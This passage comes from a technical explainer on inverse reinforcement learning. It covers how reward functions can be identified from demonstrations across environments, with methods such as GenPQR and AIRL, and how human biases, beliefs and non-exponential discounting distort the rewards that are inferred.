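*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor with a method called GenPQR. In each state s, the observer chooses a probability distribution μ over the actions and specifies k(s), the average reward under μ. An anchor is the special case where μ puts all its probability on one action, while a uniform μ fixes the unweighted average reward across the actions.

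The calculation uses standard tools. A classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives log π. A series of regressions then estimates Q^μ, the long-run total for an imaginary agent that chooses actions according to μ and earns log π(a|s) − k(s) at each step. The reward is Q^μ(s,a), minus the average of Q^μ over μ in that state, plus k(s). Unlike AIRL, the method doesn't have to run a policy, so it can work from a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

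The accuracy of its answer depends on k. In the original two-state world, setting the plain average to zero in both states gives a reward of 0.25 for the demonstrator's preferred button and −0.25 for the other. These rewards are log π plus a constant, which is the entangled reward that the normalisation was supposed to replace.

A second dataset that records outcomes without actions can provide better information. If a hospital has recorded how patients in each condition fared under the same doctors, the average outcome in each condition gives k, where μ is the doctors' policy. In the two-state world, average outcomes of 0 in A and 1 in B would let us recover the true reward.

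*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares GenPQR with DeepPQR in a simulation where the anchor is correct. DeepPQR is an earlier method that learns the value function only from steps where the demonstrator took the anchor action. Both methods start from a policy estimated by AIRL and ignore AIRL's reward. With 200 demonstrations and a rare anchor, the mean squared error in the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, the errors were much closer, at 0.70 for DeepPQR and 0.60 for GenPQR. In a separate test with 20 actions, adding 5,000 trajectories of outcomes reduced GenPQR's error from 0.443 to 0.210.

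An observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment doesn't need this further information. The same paper proves that log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

### The same reward in two environments

A second environment can replace outside knowledge of the reward. Suppose an observer watches the demonstrator before and after the buttons swap effects, and allows for the reward depending on the action. Let D be the value of B minus the value of A before the swap, and D' the same difference after it.

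In A, the log-odds of "switch" against "stay" are 0.5 before the change and −0.5 after it. Any reward for pressing the button itself is the same both times, so the whole difference must come from where the button leads. This gives 0.5D + 0.5D' = 1. The observer can also calculate how much more "stay" earns in B than in A, which is 0.5 + 0.5D from the original behaviour and 1.5D' − 0.5 from the new behaviour. These must be equal, and together the two equations give D = D' = 1. "Stay" therefore earns 1 more in B than in A, and pressing "switch" has no reward of its own.

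Cao and colleagues generalise this argument. Their description of the rewards that fit one environment gives an expression for r(s,a) in terms of an unknown value function. A second environment gives another expression for the same reward, and setting the two equal produces one linear equation for every state and action. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the environments. The pair is value-distinguishing if the equations

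w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')|s,a] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')|s,a]

can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. In other words, no shaping in the first environment, other than by a constant potential, is also a shaping in the second. Their Theorem 2 states that the two policies then either determine the reward up to a constant or show that no single reward explains both.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Paul Rolland and colleagues turned this into a rank test and showed that it is both necessary and sufficient. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, and the constant solutions account for one degree of freedom, so the rank must be 2n − 1. They also gave conditions under which data that fail the test still suffice to train an optimal agent in a particular new environment. This is useful because an engineer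 usually has a target environment in mind and can ignore ambiguities that don't affect it.

Observing a demonstrator under two discount factors can pin the reward down, just as observing one under two sets of dynamics can. A more patient demonstrator gives future rewards more weight, which helps separate them from present ones. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are always enough in a standard class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. They are also enough in the two-state world, but not on the checkerboard, where even a very patient demonstrator has no control over colour. On a 10-by-10 board with two discount factors, the equations have rank 198, one short of the required 199.

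A deadline can also provide the missing comparison. In the two-state world, the demonstrator presses each button half the time at its last decision, which shows that neither button is rewarding in itself. One decision earlier, it favours B with log-odds of 0.5. Since γ = 0.5, B must be worth 1 more than A. Cao and colleagues extend Kim and colleagues' result on deadlines to random outcomes and to tasks with any known reward at the end.

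### Why similar environments add little

These theorems assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. In practice, the observer has a limited number of demonstrations, so two environments can pass the rank test and still be nearly useless together for identifying the reward.

In the two-state world, with its four reward entries, the rewards that fit one environment form a line if we ignore added constants. A second environment gives another line, and the true reward is where they meet. Sampling error shifts both lines slightly. If they meet at a wide angle, the crossing point barely moves, but if they are almost parallel, it can move a long way. The table shows the angle for four possible second environments, and how often an agent in A would press "switch" there under the true reward and under log π, both of which fit the original world perfectly.

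| Second environment | Angle between the lines | "Switch" in A, true reward | "Switch" in A, log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buttons swap effects | 53° | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 15° | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| Each button works 90% of the time | 4.8° | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| Each button works 99% of the time | 0.46° | 62.0% | 62.2% |

All four pass the rank test, but in the last one an observer would need about 170,000 choices in A before the gap between the two predictions reached two standard errors. After the swap, a few dozen choices would be enough.

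*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that the rank condition cannot guarantee transfer when the observer has only demonstrations. The paper replaces the condition with principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to pairs of higher-dimensional spaces. If two demonstrators share a reward and their dynamics differ enough by this measure, a reward that nearly fits both also works well under any other dynamics. With one demonstrator, the paper guarantees transfer only to dynamics close to the original.

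The last row of the table also illustrates that second guarantee. Log π is the wrong reward, but an agent trained on it where the buttons work 99% of the time behaves almost exactly as it should. Similar dynamics provide little information about the reward because behaviour there barely depends on the part that is still unknown, so successful transfer to a slightly altered environment is weak evidence that the learned reward is free of shaping.

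### Choosing where to watch

If changing the environment is easier than collecting more demonstrations, the observer can choose the environments. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can change the weight of an object more easily than it can find another hour of a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues give a procedure for choosing environments when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

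The procedure adds up how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour was to each change in the weights across all past demonstrations. This total shows which combinations of weights the data have already determined. The procedure first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the combinations still in doubt, asks for another demonstration there and updates the estimate.

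They measure success by the loss in the worst environment, where loss is how far an agent trained on the learned reward falls short of the best possible result under the true reward. After the first phase, their bound on this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many independent combinations of weights the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations within the set cannot remove, because it comes from combinations that affect behaviour only in that outside environment.

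In one experiment, the procedure chose among ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. In the "evenly varied" sets, a reward learned in any one environment transferred about equally badly to each of the others. In the "unevenly varied" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

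| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from using several environments instead of one, and choosing them carefully added little. In the unevenly varied sets, careful choice made a large difference. The reward learned in one environment did worse than a policy copied from demonstrations in one environment, so learning a reward is no advantage in a new environment if the data leave too much of the reward undetermined.

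The version without the first phase did best, although the proof relies on that phase. In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments in which they could compute the policies exactly, so the method's usefulness for simulated bodies or real robots is still unknown.

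### How quickly the estimates improve

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, covers a single environment where the reward is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better when actions have fixed outcomes. Earlier bounds on the learned policy's imitation error shrank only as 1/√n, so cutting the bound to a tenth took 100 times as many demonstrations, rather than the ten times needed at the new rate. Unlike the 2024 work, the result doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state often. But it measures the error in each combination of weights by how much that combination affects behaviour, so errors that amount to pure shaping count as zero.

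*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* uses no features and allows any smooth reward, but its estimate converges more slowly when the state has more dimensions. If the state has d dimensions and the demonstrator's Q has smoothness β, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated, the squared error shrinks as N^(−2β/(2β+d)) after N observed steps, apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 11 times as much in ten. A lower bound has the same exponent, so no other method could achieve a better one.

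More data would bring this estimate closer to the reward that the paper's least-squares rule selects, but no closer to the true one. The rule selects the reward with the smallest average square among all those that fit. In the two-state world, the selected reward corresponds to a value difference of only 0.2 between B and A, when the true difference is 1. After the buttons swap effects, an agent trained on the selected reward heads for B 43% of the time instead of 62%.

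*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a normalisation like GenPQR's and examines how errors in the learned reward carry over to a new environment. The usual procedure solves one set of equations to learn the reward, then treats that reward as correct while solving a second set to compute a policy for the new environment, so any fitting error in the first set passes directly into the second. The paper's coupled method solves both sets together, so small fitting errors in the first largely cancel in the second. The method can't remove errors in the estimated dynamics, and it needs data from the new environment in advance, though not necessarily from an expert.

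They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the altered one. In the setting with the least randomness in the new policy, the mean squared error in the estimated state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7, but the policy's loss relative to the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The anchor was giving no treatment. The analysis assumes the anchor is correct, so the gains are in how accurately the method estimates the normalised reward. A hospital would still have to decide whether leaving a patient untreated really has the reward the anchor assigns.

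## What if the demonstrator is a human being who errs?

To test AIRL, Fu and colleagues wrote a reward, trained a policy on it, used recordings of that policy as the expert demonstrations and hid the reward from the learner. They could then compare the learned reward with the one they wrote, but the demonstrator was an algorithm built to maximise a reward rather than a person. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier researchers found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

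### What the method assumes about a person

For g to equal a person's true reward up to a constant, five things must hold in addition to the conditions on the reward and the dynamics:

- The person's choices are soft-optimal, so departures from the best action are random and not habitual.
- The learner uses the right weight for the entropy bonus.
- The person discounts exponentially, with the same γ as the learner.
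- The person knows where each action leads.
- The learner's description of the state includes everything the person responds to.

The two-state world illustrates what happens to g when one of these fails. The person earns 1 in B and 0 in A, except in the last row. The learner assumes an entropy weight of 1, γ = 0.5 and correct beliefs. In the rows with two percentages, no state-only reward fits exactly, so the last column gives the best fit.

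| The person | Chance of heading for B | g(B) − g(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the assumptions | 62% | 1 |
| Has an entropy weight of 0.5 | 73% | 2 |
| Discounts with γ = 0.9 | 71% | 1.8 |
| Avoids "switch" out of habit, as if it cost 0.5 | 52% from A, 74% from B | 1.41 |
| Thinks each button works only 75% of the time | 56% | 0.5 |
| Thinks each button does the opposite of its label | 38% | −1 |
| Is one of a group in which half prefer B and half prefer A | 47% from A, 53% from B | 0 |

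Most of these errors change only the size of the preference. In the last row, however, everyone in the group has a preference, but g shows none. People who like B are usually in B and stay there, and likewise for A, so the pooled record looks like a mild reluctance to press "switch". If g could depend on the action, it would reward "stay", which nobody in the group cares about.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead assume a person always takes the best action but has reasons the observer cannot see. If these reasons follow a particular bell-shaped distribution and change independently at every step, the choice probabilities are the same as for a soft-optimal agent. A preference for A or B that lasts all day breaks this independence, as does a taxi passenger's destination.

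### Wanting one state and heading for the other

The person who thinks the buttons do the opposite of their labels wants to be in B. In A, this person presses "stay" 62% of the time, expecting to move to B, but remains in A. In B, they press "switch" 62% of the time, expecting to remain in B, but move to A.

AIRL learns from where the actions actually lead, so in its data the person goes to A 62% of the time from either state. This is the original demonstrator's behaviour with A and B exchanged, so g ends up 1 higher in A than in B. The consistency check on state-only rewards finds no problem and the discriminator reaches its optimum, but an agent trained on g will seek out the state that the person was trying to leave.

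Anyone choosing between two buttons who could clearly see the result would soon notice the mistake. People get less feedback when harm is delayed or hidden, as with a medicine whose side effects take years to appear. An observer with long-term records might know about the side effects when the patient does not, and would wrongly infer that the patient wanted them.

Rawat and Rust treat this as part of the identification problem. A person's behaviour depends on rewards, beliefs and a discount factor together. In the two-state world, that makes nine unknown numbers: four rewards, four believed probabilities (one for each button in each state) and one discount factor. The behaviour supplies only two numbers. Economists usually remove the unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption,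 and point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics (AIRL is one), make it implicitly.

An observer who already knows that the person wants B can instead use the 38% to infer what the person believes about the buttons. Rawat and Rust describe a study that does this with professional tennis players. A server's reward is reasonably clear, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances with each direction of serve, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. They attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This approach needs the reward as an input, so it can't help someone who wants to use IRL to find the reward.

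Some cognitive scientists infer beliefs and desires together by modelling people as planners who may act on false beliefs. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from mistaken beliefs.

### When a small mistake in the model matters

Skalse and Abate worked out which mistakes about the demonstrator are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. For the soft-optimal model, the only harmless mistake is a wrong entropy weight, and only if the person's true weight is the same in every state. A driver who concentrates in heavy traffic and drifts on an empty road does not meet this condition. For a model of perfectly optimal choice, no mistake is harmless.

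A third model, the Boltzmann-rational model, does better on an easier test, in which the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policy. In this model, action probabilities depend on Q-values that assume all later actions are optimal, with no entropy bonus. It passes the test for any demonstrator who gives every action some probability and whose most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones, whatever the size and pattern of their other errors.

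None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank policies identically, to 1. It proves that if γ or the dynamics are even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. A slightly wrong γ is therefore not guaranteed to give a roughly correct ranking, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would.

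Shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.91 and the person's γ is 0.90. The learner can add 0.91Φ(s') − Φ(s) to its reward, for any potential Φ, without affecting the fit. Under the person's γ, only 0.90Φ(s') − Φ(s) is pure shaping, so the remaining 0.01Φ(s') acts as a real reward for reaching s'. Φ can be arbitrarily large, and a potential of 1,000 adds a reward of 10.

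Assuming the wrong dynamics does similar damage when rewards can depend on the next state. If a button is assumed to lead to B with probability 0.9 and to A otherwise, a bonus of 100 for landing in B and a penalty of 900 for landing in A average to zero. If the true probability of landing in B is 0.91, they actually average to 10.

Both papers mention that restricting the set of possible rewards might remove such cases. AIRL's state-only g does this for the discount factor, if actions have fixed outcomes and all the states are linked. Write γₚ for the person's discount factor and γₗ for the learner's. At the optimum,

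g(s) + γₗh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γₚV(s') − V(s).

By the same argument as in the original proof, γₗh − γₚV must be the same in every state. Solving for g gives

g(s) = r(s) + (γₚ/γₗ − 1)V(s) + constant.

The error is now a fixed multiple of the person's soft value function V, and it goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other. So the worst case in Skalse and Abate's theorem does not arise here. The error can still be large, because values add up rewards over many steps. It also makes g depend on the training environment, as V does, which the split was supposed to prevent. With γₚ = 0.9 and γₗ = 0.99, g contains the true reward minus about 9% of V. Suppose a waiting room and a corridor both give no reward, but the waiting room's value is 10 higher because of what is behind the next door. Then g is 0.91 lower for the waiting room than for the corridor. This penalty remains in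 g even if the door is later locked and the waiting room loses its extra value.

Errors of this kind are likely when the demonstrator is human. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and that researchers often choose the discount factor γ somewhat arbitrarily.

The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed behaviour can produce large errors in the reward. In the two-state world, someone who gains 0.01 from being in B goes to B 50.1% of the time, and someone who gains 0.01 from being in A goes to B 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the record can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This example is less worrying than the theorem, because someone with such a weak preference loses little from the mistake. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the scale of a reward, so it counts reversing a weak preference as heavily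 as reversing a strong one.

### Preferences that change with time

An agent that discounts exponentially and prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it tomorrow if nothing else changes. People seem to lack this consistency, and behavioural scientists often find that hyperbolic discounting describes them better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant.

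*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But once the person has joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

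The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this. A resolute person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy it. The rewards and the discounting are the same in all three cases.

A learner that assumes exponential discounting will misread the naive person. An exponential discounter who gets the same reward from going home with or without a gym membership would buy one before going home only if buying it were itself rewarding, so the learner would infer that the person likes buying gym memberships.

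Even if we know how the person discounts, the reward remains ambiguous, though in a different way. The behaviour of a naive or sophisticated person who makes random errors still leaves one free number per state in the reward, as shaping does, but AIRL's shaping term no longer describes this freedom. With exponential discounting, the potentials cancel because every step is discounted by the same factor. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, they would cancel only if the factor in front of h(s') were 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third. A naive person also restarts this sequence at every decision. Skalse and Abate prove that for any choice of the free numbers, some reward produces the same behaviour, but finding it requires knowing the dynamics and working backwards from the end of the episode. They give no simple formula, and say there generally isn't one.

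Some of the rewards that fit such a person imply different best policies for an exponential discounter. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment where episodes must end, unless the exponential discounter's γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one. Even then, it happens in some environments. An observer with unlimited data and the correct discount function therefore cannot always work out the best policy for a more patient agent. The proofs allow the reward to depend on the action and the next state, so a state-only reward might be easier to identify.

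### What researchers have measured with people

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) is the most detailed test of AIRL on human data. It studies taxi drivers' routes using GPS records of 10,609 taxis in Shanghai over six days in April 2015. Zhao and Liang kept only trips with passengers that covered at least 15 stretches of road, which left 24,470 trips in a network of 712 stretches.

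Standard AIRL did badly in Zhao and Liang's preliminary tests. Its simulated drivers took very long routes or drove in loops without arriving, probably because the learned reward did not depend on the destination. Zhao and Liang therefore added information about the destination, such as the shortest distance to it, to the inputs of the reward term, the potential and the policy. Their reward term also depends on the direction of the turn, because drivers may prefer to go straight on.

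They compared the simulated routes with real ones, checked the probability each method assigned to real routes, and compared predicted traffic on each road with actual traffic. Their version of AIRL predicted routes better than GAIL, behavioural cloning (which trains a policy directly to predict the driver's next action) and three models from transport research. It also did best on trips to destinations missing from the training data. Behavioural cloning did much worse than AIRL on those trips when trained on 100 or 1,000 trips, but about as well when trained on 10,000.

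These are all tests of imitation. Zhao and Liang suggest that their method beats GAIL because it recovers the underlying reward better, but they compared policies. The recovery theorem also does not apply, because their g can depend on the action. New destinations did not change the dynamics, and the policy could head for a new one without retraining because it received the distance to each destination from a map. Zhao and Liang also show how predicted routes change when they remove a road from the map. This is closer to a transfer test, but the closure was hypothetical, and there were no real trips to compare with the predictions.

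*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses AIRL on demonstrations from real traffic to predict what drivers will do, and treats the reward as a surrogate signal for training the policy. During training, it adds random noise to the drivers' recorded actions to match the policy's randomness. This helps the discriminator, but part of the drivers' apparent randomness, which sets the scale of the reward, is then the added noise.

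*Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) focuses more on motives. It learns a policy and a reward from real travel survey data, explains the policy with a simpler model, and uses the reward to work out how much people gain from different sequences of activities. The simpler model can show which factors predict the policy's choices, but it can't show that the reward is right.

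Some well-known results on human driving come from forms of IRL other than AIRL. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, fits a maximum entropy model to data from nearly 3,000 vehicles on a Los Angeles motorway. The model has no separate shaping potential, so its results don't show whether AIRL can separate reward from shaping when the demonstrators are human.

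The study of serial readers by Lee, Sudhir and Wang comes closest to testing the reward itself. According to Rawat and Rust, it is one of two studies in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group would respond in a field experiment. A model that only copied the control group could not have predicted any response. But if the treatment changed only what people paid, and not where their actions led, even an entangled reward could have predicted the response, as in the example of the subsidy for pressing "switch". Lee, Sudhir and Wang also relied on a known reward for quitting, which AIRL alone does not provide.

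### Explaining a choice and endorsing it

Even if a learner avoids all these errors and finds the reward that drives a person's choices, the person might not want a machine to pursue it. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish they didn't, and a reward that explains the smoking will include the craving. If some taxi drivers take the long way round to raise the fare, a reward that explains their routes will favour detours, which don't help a passenger who wants directions.

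In the gym example, it isn't clear which choice the person endorses. At the start they want to exercise later, and at the gym they want to go home. Skalse and Abate point out that with such preferences, "a better policy" no longer has a single meaning. Someone has to decide which moment's preference counts, and they can't infer that from what the person did.

Demonstrations may not be enough to distinguish a mistake from a desire. A person who wants B but confuses the buttons for A and B produces the same data as a person who wants A and understands the buttons. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one set of data and a preference for simpler explanations are not enough, in general, to learn both a person's reward and how that person chooses actions. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other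 sources of information.

An engineer could accept all this and still prefer a learned reward to a copied policy. A useful robot doesn't require a perfect account of human motives, and an agent trained on a roughly correct reward can adapt where one that copies actions can't, as Fu and colleagues' disabled ant did. In the example of the person who thinks the buttons work only 75% of the time, the learner underestimates the preference for B by half. But after the buttons swap effects, an agent trained on g heads for B 56% of the time, compared with 44% for one that copies the person's button presses. An agent that maximised g without an entropy bonus would head for B every time. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 study in which rewards learned by IRL guided self-driving cars well in situations they had not met in training.

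This argument holds only if the errors don't change the order of the outcomes. For the person who has the buttons backwards, the swap makes their belief true. An agent that copies their button presses now heads for B 62% of the time, while an agent trained on g heads for A just as often.
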